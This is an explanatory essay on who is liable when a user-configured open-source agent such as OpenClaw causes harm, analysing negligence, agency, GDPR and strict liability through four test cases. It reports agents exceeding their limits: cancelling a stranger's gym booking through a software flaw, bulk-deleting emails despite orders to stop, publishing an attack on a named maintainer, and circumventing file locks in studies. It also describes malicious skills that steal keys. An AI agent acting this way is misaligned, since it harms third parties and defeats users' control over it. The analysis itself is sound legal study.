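# Who bears responsibility when a user-configured open-source agent causes harm

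## User-configured agents, the people behind them and what liability means

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages, running programs or using websites, towards a goal someone has set. Companies sell many agents as finished services. Users assemble others on their own computers by downloading a free open-source program, connecting a company's model to it, adding extensions written by strangers, and deciding what the agent may do without asking permission.

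When such an agent injures someone, destroys files or leaks private data, several people have contributed to the harm, and most of them don't know one another. The person harmed needs to know which of them has to pay. In both the European Union and the United States, the answer comes largely from general rules on accidents, products and employment, which judges and legislators developed without such software in mind. Some of those rules are changing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software even if they took every care, begins to apply on 9 December 2026.

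### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, the best-known program of this kind, is an agent framework, a program that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts. A beginner's handbook from Tsinghua University Press describes its design. The gateway, a single process that runs continuously on the user's machine, passes messages along, calls tools, checks permissions and stores data. The user sends orders and receives results through chat channels such as Telegram or Discord. The model interprets each order, splits the job into small steps and picks a tool for each. The tools then open files, run commands, operate a browser or start scheduled jobs.

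The framework comes without a model, so the user must choose one. The reporter who tried the program for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* typed in a name, picked a personality and a "vibe", chose Anthropic's Claude over ChatGPT, and connected WhatsApp and Telegram. To use an online model, a user normally enters a key, a code linked to the user's own paid account with the model provider. The user therefore has a contract directly with the provider, and the framework's developers are not party to it. The provider can also cut off access, as Anthropic did to Claude subscribers using OpenClaw in April 2026 because of the cost, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. A user who runs a downloaded model at home does not depend on such a provider from day to day.

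Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs, the web and chat apps. Its developers also designed it to take the initiative, whereas older assistants mostly wait for a command. Users typically let it run system commands, read local files, call outside services and install further extensions, according to *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a safety notice on Shanghai Jian Qiao University's website.

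Those extensions are skills, add-ons that teach the agent a task or give it a tool. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that other users create most of them. People share them through ClawHub, a public registry. Outside companies also supply security tools. OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page announces the project's partnership with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal on the security of skills, and the chipmaker NVIDIA offers a package that installs OpenClaw with downloadable models and a protective layer for running them.

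Last, the user sets permissions, which determine the kinds of action the agent can take without asking first. OpenClaw has approvals for single requests, limits on commands, and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer. Simplify's job-site profile *OpenClaw Foundation* states that approvals and sandboxing are off until the user turns them on. A job-site profile is weak evidence for a technical default, and defaults can change between releases.

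| Part | Who supplies it | Who controls it once the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The maintainers (whoever develops and publishes it), free of charge | The user, who can change the settings and even the code |
| Model | A company, online or as a download | The company if online, the user if downloaded |
| Accounts and devices | Ordinary service companies, through the user | The user, though a service company can block access |
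| Skills | Mostly strangers, through a registry | The user, who can remove them but rarely reads their code |
| Security tools | Outside companies and volunteers | The user, who decides whether to run them |
| Permissions | The maintainers, who set the defaults | The user |

The right-hand column of the table mostly names the user, but users have that control in practice only if they understand the settings. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg News that the project is for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing" (the story also ran in The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*). Its actual users are a wider group. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) is a guide for people without that background, and the Shanghai notice warns against strangers on social media who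 install OpenClaw for a fee and may plant malicious programs in the process. A user who has it installed this way may never have seen the permissions screen.

### Who runs and pays for OpenClaw

Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program as Clawdbot in November 2025. Li recounts what followed in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. In late January 2026, the program collected 80,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within days. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, it was renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw, all within a week. By March it had passed 260,000 stars.

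In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and already sponsored the project, and that he was working to turn OpenClaw into a foundation. The foundation is now an American non-profit with 501(c)(3) status, the usual tax-exempt status for charities. In its founding announcement, OpenClaw named ten paid staff, six of them engineers, alongside many volunteers, and committed the foundation to keeping the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter it. By the foundation's own count, people start 4.5 million new OpenClaw agents every week.

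The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September 2026 (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). One of the core maintainers also works on Red Hat's OpenClaw team, and the Chinese company Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and ClawHub. Steinberger still "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while leading an OpenAI team that works on shared product improvements.

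An injured person who wants to sue OpenClaw's "maintainer" would find a charity with a small staff, a founder paid by OpenAI, employees lent by at least two other companies, and thousands of volunteers. Possibly none of them has any tie to the company whose model the agent ran on. In the best-known incident, the agent ran on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

### Four test cases

That incident is the gym case. On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an OpenClaw agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. An incident database entry, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, places it in Melbourne, though an AI system wrote that entry's text. As The Next Web retells the ABC's account, with the user appearing only as Andrew, things went like this:

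1. Andrew asked the agent to book him into a popular class. The agent did so, and found that a flaw in the booking software let it reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.
2. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.
3. The agent's reply stated that it had already cancelled the place of the person in first position, as a test of what it could do, and that Andrew now stood third.
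4. He told it to undo the change. It could not. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue.
5. He had the agent draft an email to the software provider disclosing the flaw, and approved it before it went out.

Andrew never asked for anyone to be removed. It is unclear whether the removal came before or after his question about the waiting list. The Next Web, relying on the ABC, puts it before. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after. A notice from the country's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), fits that second order better, since it describes the removal as a way of achieving the task the user had requested. The agent's message is in the past tense, which suits the first order, but it could also describe a test the agent ran in the minutes after the question. The order matters because, if the removal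 came first, Andrew had asked only for a gym class. If it came after his question, there is more force in the objection of the security researcher Florian Roth, who pointed out that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature of the system offered. In either case, whether Andrew was careless is a question for negligence law.

The account rests entirely on Andrew's word and the messages he showed reporters. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products. The software provider would not discuss specific security matters, Anthropic did not answer the ABC, and nobody appears to have contacted the stranger. The model is also uncertain. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives it as Claude Opus 4.6, while Steinberger told Information Age that nobody had specified it. A court would want to see the logs,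 but the legal questions are the same whether or not every detail is right.

The inbox case has a better witness in Summer Yue, who directs alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. For weeks she had used OpenClaw on a test inbox, where it worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The real inbox was much larger, and the job filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the agent compressed the earlier text to make room and lost her instruction. It began deleting messages in bulk. She sent orders to stop from her phone, but they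 had no effect, and she had to run to the computer and shut the programs down by hand. Dataconomy puts the loss at over 200 emails.

Only the user was harmed here, so the question is what she could claim from the people who supplied the agent's parts. If some of the emails had been a client's only copies of something, she could also be a defendant.

In an episode from the same winter, the harm reached people other than the user. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw send him a news digest every morning. The Star reports that after he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Boyd called the software "dangerous" and rewrote parts of its code to reduce the risks. Steinberger answered that it was "simply not done yet".

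The skill case represents incidents involving malicious skills. According to the Shanghai notice, investigators have confirmed that several OpenClaw skills are malicious or potentially unsafe, and such a skill can steal keys or install a hidden way into the computer. Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, had already shown how easily an attacker could reach users through ClawHub. For the test, suppose a user installs a free skill from a public registry. The skill works as described, but it also copies the user's passwords and a folder of clients' messages to a stranger, who empties a bank account and publishes some of the messages. The skill's author used a false name and nobody can find them. The remaining candidates for responsibility are the registry, any company that scanned the skill, the maintainers and the user.

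In the fictional heating case, a user who wants lower bills gives an OpenClaw agent control of the heating, through a skill that a volunteer wrote, and lets it change settings without asking. The agent runs on a company's online model. One freezing night it switches the heating off while a guest is staying. A pipe bursts, the guest slips on the wet stairs and breaks a hip, and the water ruins the drive that held the only copies of the family's photographs. The example deliberately leaves out why the agent switched the heating off, because a vague instruction, an error by the model, a fault in the skill and a badly chosen default would each suggest that a different person is responsible.

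### Senses of "responsible"

People who argued about the gym case in August were often answering different questions.

Some were talking about causes. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the booking system's flaw the vulnerability. All three descriptions can be true at once. Causal responsibility only requires that the outcome would have been different without a person's act or omission, so there are nearly always more causes than people who should pay.

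Moral responsibility is about blame, and depends on what a person knew, meant and could have done. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks how Andrew could have acted more responsibly, given that he had simply asked for a gym appointment and that AI companies advertise agents for such chores.

Civil responsibility, or liability, is a duty to compensate the person harmed. A person who is liable is often also to blame, but not always. A driver who glances away for a second may owe a very large sum in compensation, while someone who acts maliciously may owe nothing in a civil court if nobody is harmed.

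Criminal responsibility leads to punishment by the state. It usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, and a higher standard of proof than civil liability does. If a person had deliberately used the gym's flaw to remove a rival, a prosecutor might have a case under a computer-misuse law. That case would be much harder to make against a user who learned of the removal afterwards and tried to reverse it.

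Regulatory responsibility is owed to a public authority. A company can break a duty to test or document its AI system, and be fined for it, before anyone is harmed. A company that has met every regulatory duty may still have to compensate someone.

The agent itself cannot bear any of the legal kinds of responsibility. "Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, in remarks reprinted by The Next Web. Delaney listed several parties who might be liable in the gym case: Andrew, the designers of the agent program, the company behind the model, and the business whose booking system had the flaw.

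### Four ideas from the law of compensation

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. To win, the customer must show that the shopkeeper owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable shopkeeper would have done, and thereby caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. If the shopkeeper had put out a sign and dried the floor quickly, the customer might recover nothing for the same fall. For AI agents, nobody has yet settled what a reasonable person would do. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, cited in PYMNTS, warn that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards are settled.

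Strict liability can apply even when the defendant took reasonable care. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds its owner, the manufacturer has to pay even if its factory ran every sensible check. The owner must prove only that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. In the heating case, the guest would not have to prove under strict liability that a programmer was careless, but would have to establish that the software was a defective product and who counts as its manufacturer.

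Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed. If a pizza company's driver dents a parked car during a delivery, the car's owner can claim from the company, even if the company chose and trained the driver well. The rule is appealing for AI agents because they also run errands for somebody, but it requires a wrongdoer other than the party who pays, and software cannot legally commit a wrong.

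Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a builder's digger cuts a power cable in the street and the café next door has to close for the day, the café's lost takings are pure economic loss, because nothing in the café was damaged. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award such losses in negligence, partly because one careless act can cost a whole town money. If the power cut had also spoiled the food in the café's freezer, that would be property damage, and the café would have a stronger claim.

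This last idea sharply divides the test cases. Every system of liability covers physical injuries like the guest's broken hip. The emptied bank account in the skill case is a purely financial loss. Lost emails and photographs fall somewhere in between, because courts and legislators have long disagreed over whether data is property. The stranger at the gym lost a place in a queue, which is hard to describe even as a financial loss. That incident drew the most attention, but it would probably support the weakest claim for damages.

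### Whether a court has ruled

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on harm from an open-source agent that its user configured. The lawsuits so far concern companies' finished products, and PYMNTS cites two. In one, against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that the AI tool had acted as an agent of the employers, which could make the vendor directly liable. In the other, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI for product liability and negligence.

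The closest appeal court ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against computer intrusion, and a similar Californian law. It complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

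On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. The court had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent helps a user navigate it, which was a new question according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The judges decided that the user does, partly because the software routed what was on the screen through the user's own device. For the purposes of the statute, the agent is "a tool, not a person" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026).

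The ruling does not establish that OpenClaw's users bear all the responsibility, even though OpenClaw also runs on the user's device and its maintainers have less to do with any single task than Perplexity has with its assistant's. The judges were interpreting one word in one statute, at a preliminary stage of a dispute between two companies in which nobody had been hurt. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that they did not decide whether a developer can be liable for its agent in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and defective products. They also did not rule out that a developer might control an agent closely enough to count as the one who gained access. The guest with the broken hip would have to argue from the general rules, starting with whether the user took reasonable care.

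## The user's duty of care when setting permissions

To win a negligence claim against the user who put the agent in charge of the heating, the guest has to prove that the user owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of injury. American states share these elements, with local differences. In the EU, national law sets them. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

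The guest should have little trouble showing that the user owed a duty of care. People who create a risk of physical injury or property damage ordinarily owe care to those they put at risk, and letting software control the heating of an occupied house in midwinter creates such a risk. Someone who has lost only money has a harder case. The main fault provision of the German Civil Code, for instance, covers harm to life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not purely financial loss.

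Breach depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the user's position. American courts weigh the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in which leaving out the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent with free control of the heating has a 1 in 500 chance each winter of causing a €50,000 accident. The expected loss is €100. Setting a minimum temperature that the agent can't override takes five minutes, so a user who doesn't set one is careless. Courts seldom have such numbers, but they make the same comparison.

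Causation means that the missing precaution would have prevented the accident. Say the user failed to require approval before the agent switched the heating off. If the user was asleep that night, the request would have gone unanswered and the heating would have stayed on. If the user was awake and in the habit of tapping "allow" without reading, they would have approved the request, so its absence did not cause the fall. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares causal puzzles about AI with those in medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped the patient. He argues that tort law already has ways of handling such puzzles.

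The harm is foreseeable if it is of the kind that made the conduct risky, and most people would expect a burst pipe in an unheated house during a frost. The guest does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the agent's reasoning.

### What a reasonable user does

With no ruling to follow, a judge would probably start with published advice. Such advice shows which dangers people knew about on a given date and which precautions they could have taken, though it does not bind anyone.

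The most authoritative document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May. It is meant for organisations, and the agencies tell them to anticipate what could go wrong and to consider whether something less risky than an agent would do the job. Two weeks later, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, published advice on OpenClaw in its *Case Study* (2026), which covers individuals as well as companies. In August, the day after the gym story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review what they do, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

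Security guidance consistently recommends limiting an agent's access. OpenClaw's security documentation recommends starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening it later. IMDA prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one that can do everything, and advises against giving any of them access to payments or sensitive personal data. It also recommends giving an agent its own accounts and running it on a separate device or cloud machine, to limit what a mistake or break-in can affect. Krebs on Security calls this kind of isolation a core tenet of securing agents.

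Singapore's IMDA recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, and having the system itself enforce this wherever possible. An instruction typed into the chat is a poor substitute, because the agent may bypass or "forget" it. OpenClaw's documentation describes such instructions as "soft guidance only". IMDA also suggests a simple test, in which the user asks the agent to clean up a folder and checks that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting anything.

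Updates matter more for OpenClaw than for most programs. According to IMDA, by late April 2026 a public database listed over 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than ten of them critical, and the project had issued over 100 releases. If an attacker broke in through a known vulnerability that summer, a user still running February's version would find it hard to justify not having updated.

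IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially one that can run commands or use accounts. It recommends keeping logs where a restart won't erase them, which would also help a court work out what happened. It also recommends placing any emergency stop where the agent cannot reach it. For a home user, an emergency stop probably means knowing how to shut the program down or cut off its access to accounts, and having tried it once.

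A court would not expect every user to adopt all of these practices. IMDA describes them as practices that users "can consider adopting". A spare computer costs hundreds of euros, which is a lot to ask of someone whose agent summarises the news, but switching on approvals for deletions takes a minute.

### "The user set the permissions, so the user is responsible"

This argument depends on three premises: that the user understood the setting, could foresee what the agent did, and could have stopped it.

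OpenClaw's documentation confirms that sandboxing and approval prompts for commands are both off by default, and calls the lack of prompts an intentional choice about the user's experience. Many users have therefore kept the default permissions without choosing them. Whether the default makes the software defective is a question for product liability. IMDA takes the view that users should accept the risks of such settings intentionally, not because they overlooked a default.

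Even users who see permission prompts approve most of them. The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

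Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. But Yan (2026), who had no product to sell, found something similar among people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 of them supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the excessive ones. About a third of that group let the agent read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work file.

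Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. The comparison is weak, since Yan assigned some later recruits to the rule-writing group without randomising, and nobody stood to lose anything real. Still, setting their own rules evidently did not make people stricter.

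Part of the problem is that permission prompts can contain too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes users who see only "Allow this action?" as "essentially guessing", and notes that clicking "always allow" silently widens what the agent may do later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do. People can exercise judgement when they understand the question. By Anthropic's count, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of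 single commands.

In a negligence case, this evidence can help or hurt the user. A click on an unreadable prompt is weak proof that the user understood and accepted a danger. But the standard of care is objective, and a careless habit does not become reasonable because everyone shares it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Users who know they click through prompts have a reason to stop relying on them and to give the agent less access.

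### Foreseeing and stopping the agent

Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that OpenClaw makes it easy for an agent to pursue a goal by "methods the user never anticipated". If so, a user can argue that the agent's act was unforeseeable. But in law only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and the considerable evidence that agents exceed their tasks weakens the user's argument.

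Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, in which a careless agent could do damage, for instance by deleting the only copy of some passwords. Over about 7,500 runs, agents in the three more permissive frameworks did something out of scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the framework and model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% in the one framework that asks before continuing. The gap between the frameworks is more informative than the absolute rates, which don't reflect ordinary use because the researchers kept only scenarios that separate cautious from reckless behaviour. OpenClaw was not among the products tested.

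When the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's overreach rate on matched scenarios fell from 17.1% to zero. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found a less complete effect. They took real coding sessions, had a second AI model continue them in the user's place, and observed three recent models in 900 such continuations. Serious overreach was uncommon overall, but when a file was locked against changes, the models usually tried to get around the lock. A written rule against this stopped two of them completely, while the third sometimes carried on. A clear instruction is therefore an easy precaution that a reasonable user would take, but users should not depend on it when the possible harm is serious.

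An agent can also respect every permission boundary and still go beyond what the user wanted, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a refusal. Someone who lets an agent write emails has allowed it to write cruel ones. The user can't be expected to predict exactly which message it will send, but can foresee that it might send a bad one.

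The premise that the user could have stopped the agent is the weakest of the three. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures, observes that greater autonomy leaves users fewer opportunities to intervene before an action takes effect. Summer Yue was watching and sent orders to stop, but they had no effect. The gym agent reported the stranger's removal only after it had happened. If users' only duty were to intervene in time, they would often escape liability.

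The usual reply is that someone who cannot supervise a tool can decline to run it. Courts in England and most American states similarly hold learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, because pedestrians have no say in who is driving. An inexperienced user who connects an agent to other people's bookings or heating puts those people in the same position as the pedestrian. On this view, the careless act is starting the agent, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have stopped it later.

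This reply faces two objections. First, a learner driver knows that they can't drive, but companies promote agents as convenient helpers, so a newcomer may not find out that supervision is hard until it fails. Second, and more seriously, if professional testers miss six out of seven dangerous commands, almost nobody can supervise an agent by reading prompts. Treating everyone who runs an agent as careless would amount to strict liability, which legislators have not enacted for users.

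Users can usually limit an agent's access without giving up the agent. A user who can't check hundreds of actions can still deny it access to a bank account or permission to delete data. Courts should therefore judge users mainly on the access they gave the agent and how they responded to warning signs, and put little weight on a single click of approval. A finding against the user would not clear anyone else, since several people can be negligent in the same accident.

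### Private users, professionals and employers

A private user has to meet the standard of an ordinary careful person, with no allowance for being new to the technology. Courts do take special knowledge into account. If the user in the heating case were a heating engineer, a court would expect them to act on what engineers know about frozen pipes.

Professionals face a stricter standard when they use an agent in their work. A lawyer who connects one to client files must take the care expected of a competent lawyer, which includes protecting confidential documents. The contract with the client usually allows claims for purely financial loss as well. IMDA similarly distinguishes between personal experiments, internal business use and public-facing services, and expects stronger safeguards in higher-risk business settings.

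An employer can be negligent in its own right by choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it too much access or failing to train the staff who watch it. It may also have to pay for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. The six-agency guidance is addressed to organisations, so a claimant could use it more forcefully against an employer than against a home user. Approval fatigue is also a weaker excuse for a company. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approvals may reflect delivery pressure, and the employer sets the deadlines.

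### When the household exception ends

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and its recitals give correspondence and address books as examples. A private user can therefore let an agent sort their inbox without becoming subject to the regulation, even though the inbox contains other people's data. Sending the messages to an online model probably does not change this, any more than using a webmail service does. The exception covers only the user, so companies that supply the means of processing must still comply with the regulation.

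Any link to professional or commercial activity ends the exception. In the skill case, the folder of clients' messages falls outside it even if the user works from home on a personal laptop. Publication can end the exception too. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, because an indefinite number of people could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court refused the exception to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. An agent that monitors a similar camera would raise the same problem.

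*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent running on OpenClaw whose contribution to a software project was rejected because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Under *Lindqvist*, a public post about a named person is not a household activity, so an agent that publishes one might take its user outside the household exemption. It is less clear whether the user counts as the "controller", the person who determines the purposes and means of the processing, if the agent posted unasked. The user started the agent and gave it somewhere to publish, but no court appears to have decided whether that is enough.

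A user who is a controller needs a legal basis for processing the data and must keep it secure. An injured person can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. Users covered by the exception are still subject to ordinary negligence and national privacy law. Privacy statutes in American states mostly bind businesses and rarely apply to private users.

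### The gym and inbox cases

If the gym was in Melbourne, the law of Victoria would govern the stranger's claim against Andrew. Victoria's Wrongs Act lists much the same factors as the American courts use: the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity. A lost place in a queue may not earn damages, but the question of care is still worth examining because the same agent might have cancelled a medical appointment.

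Andrew's original request looks reasonable. Booking a gym class is about as low-risk and non-sensitive a task as the Australian Signals Directorate could have had in mind, although he seems not to have required the agent to get his approval before dealing with an outside service. But according to the ABC's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent reported the booking flaw to him before he asked about the waiting list, so he already knew that it would use flaws in other people's systems. A careful user would have told it to stop. Andrew instead asked whether it could move him to the top of the list, at someone else's expense.

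In his defence, the agency accepts in its notice that he did not explicitly approve the removal. Steinberger also told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", so a user could reasonably have expected a refusal. His case is even stronger if the removal came before the question, because the question then could not have caused it, and his only possible failure was not restraining the agent in the few minutes after it reported the flaw. If the removal came afterwards, a court could well find him careless. His attempt to reverse it is to his credit but does not affect whether he was careless beforehand.

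Suppose a client sues Yue over the emails lost in the inbox case. She had taken real precautions by trying the agent on a test inbox for weeks and instructing it to confirm before acting. Yan concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. A careful user would have kept a backup, or withheld permission to delete emails until the agent had worked reliably on an inbox of that size. Yue's profession counts against her, because she directs research on making AI follow instructions and so had more reason than most to expect that it might not.

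The date helps Yue because neither the six-agency guidance nor the Singaporean advice existed in February 2026. A court must judge her by what a careful person knew then, so the contents of OpenClaw's documentation that month would matter. If she sued over her own lost emails, any carelessness on her part would usually reduce her damages. A user who relied on the same instruction today, with a client's only copies in the inbox, would have a much weaker defence.

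## Whether the agent's act counts as the user's act

A user who took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay for what the agent did. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes even if they hired and trained them well, and many dog owners have to pay for a bite nobody could have predicted. Suppose the user in the heating case had set a minimum temperature, tested the skill for a month and installed every update, and the agent still switched the heating off. The guest would be very unlikely to win a negligence claim against this user, and would need a rule that treats the agent's act as the user's own or makes the user pay however careful they were.

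### Authority to act for the user

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The principal must honour deals the agent makes with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, provided the belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. If a gallery owner puts an assistant in charge of the shop but privately forbids sales below €1,000, a customer who pays €900 for a painting can usually keep it.

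Software doesn't fit this definition because it can't agree to anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The result is often much the same for contracts, since nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. The federal statute on electronic signatures also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind, but doesn't specify when it is. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a July 2026 bill that would let users delegate tasks to agents, also leaves this open, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

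A seller who receives an ordinary order from a user's account has good reason to think it genuine, so a court would probably hold the user to it. A private customer could more easily escape an order for 500 kettles, since the seller should suspect a mistake.

The decision lawyers cite most often is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay because it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. The ruling therefore doesn't help someone suing a user who took reasonable care. The law of authority also does little to help the guest with the broken hip, who made no deal with the agent and didn't rely on any appearance of authority.

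### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even when the employer had forbidden the conduct. A delivery company is liable if its driver speeds against company rules and hits a cyclist, but usually not if the driver robs a bank on the way. A user is not vicariously liable for a software agent, even though running errands resembles an employee's work, because a program has no legal duties to breach and therefore commits no wrong.

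In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies proposed that someone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the helper. The court would compare the machine's conduct with what the law expects of a person in the same job or, once machines outperform people, with the conduct of comparable machines. A house-sitter who turned off the heating on a freezing night would be negligent, so a user whose agent did the same would be liable.

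The EU never enacted this. Even if a court adopted the idea by analogy, the outcome would depend on which kind of human helper it compared the agent to. Homeowners generally aren't liable for an independent plumber's negligence, because they don't control how the plumber works. The user's control over permissions makes the agent look more like an employee. Even then, a careful user would escape liability under German law, because section 831 of the Civil Code excuses an employer who proves that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care.

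### Keepers of animals and of things

The law on animals avoids the problem of a missing wrongdoer because a keeper can be liable without proof that the animal was negligent. Under American common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that it was unusually dangerous, although many states have stricter dog-bite statutes. German law makes the keeper of a pet liable without fault, while someone who keeps a domestic animal for work can avoid liability by proving they took proper care.

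Agents resemble animals in that both act without a command for each action, and both expose outsiders to a risk that the keeper chose to take on. The rule about known dangers would also suit agents quite well, since a user whose agent has already broken into one website knows of the danger, as an owner does after an animal's first bite. But these rules apply to animals, and judges are reluctant to invent new kinds of strict liability. The rules also developed mainly for injuries and property damage, whereas an agent is more likely to lose someone's money or expose their secrets.

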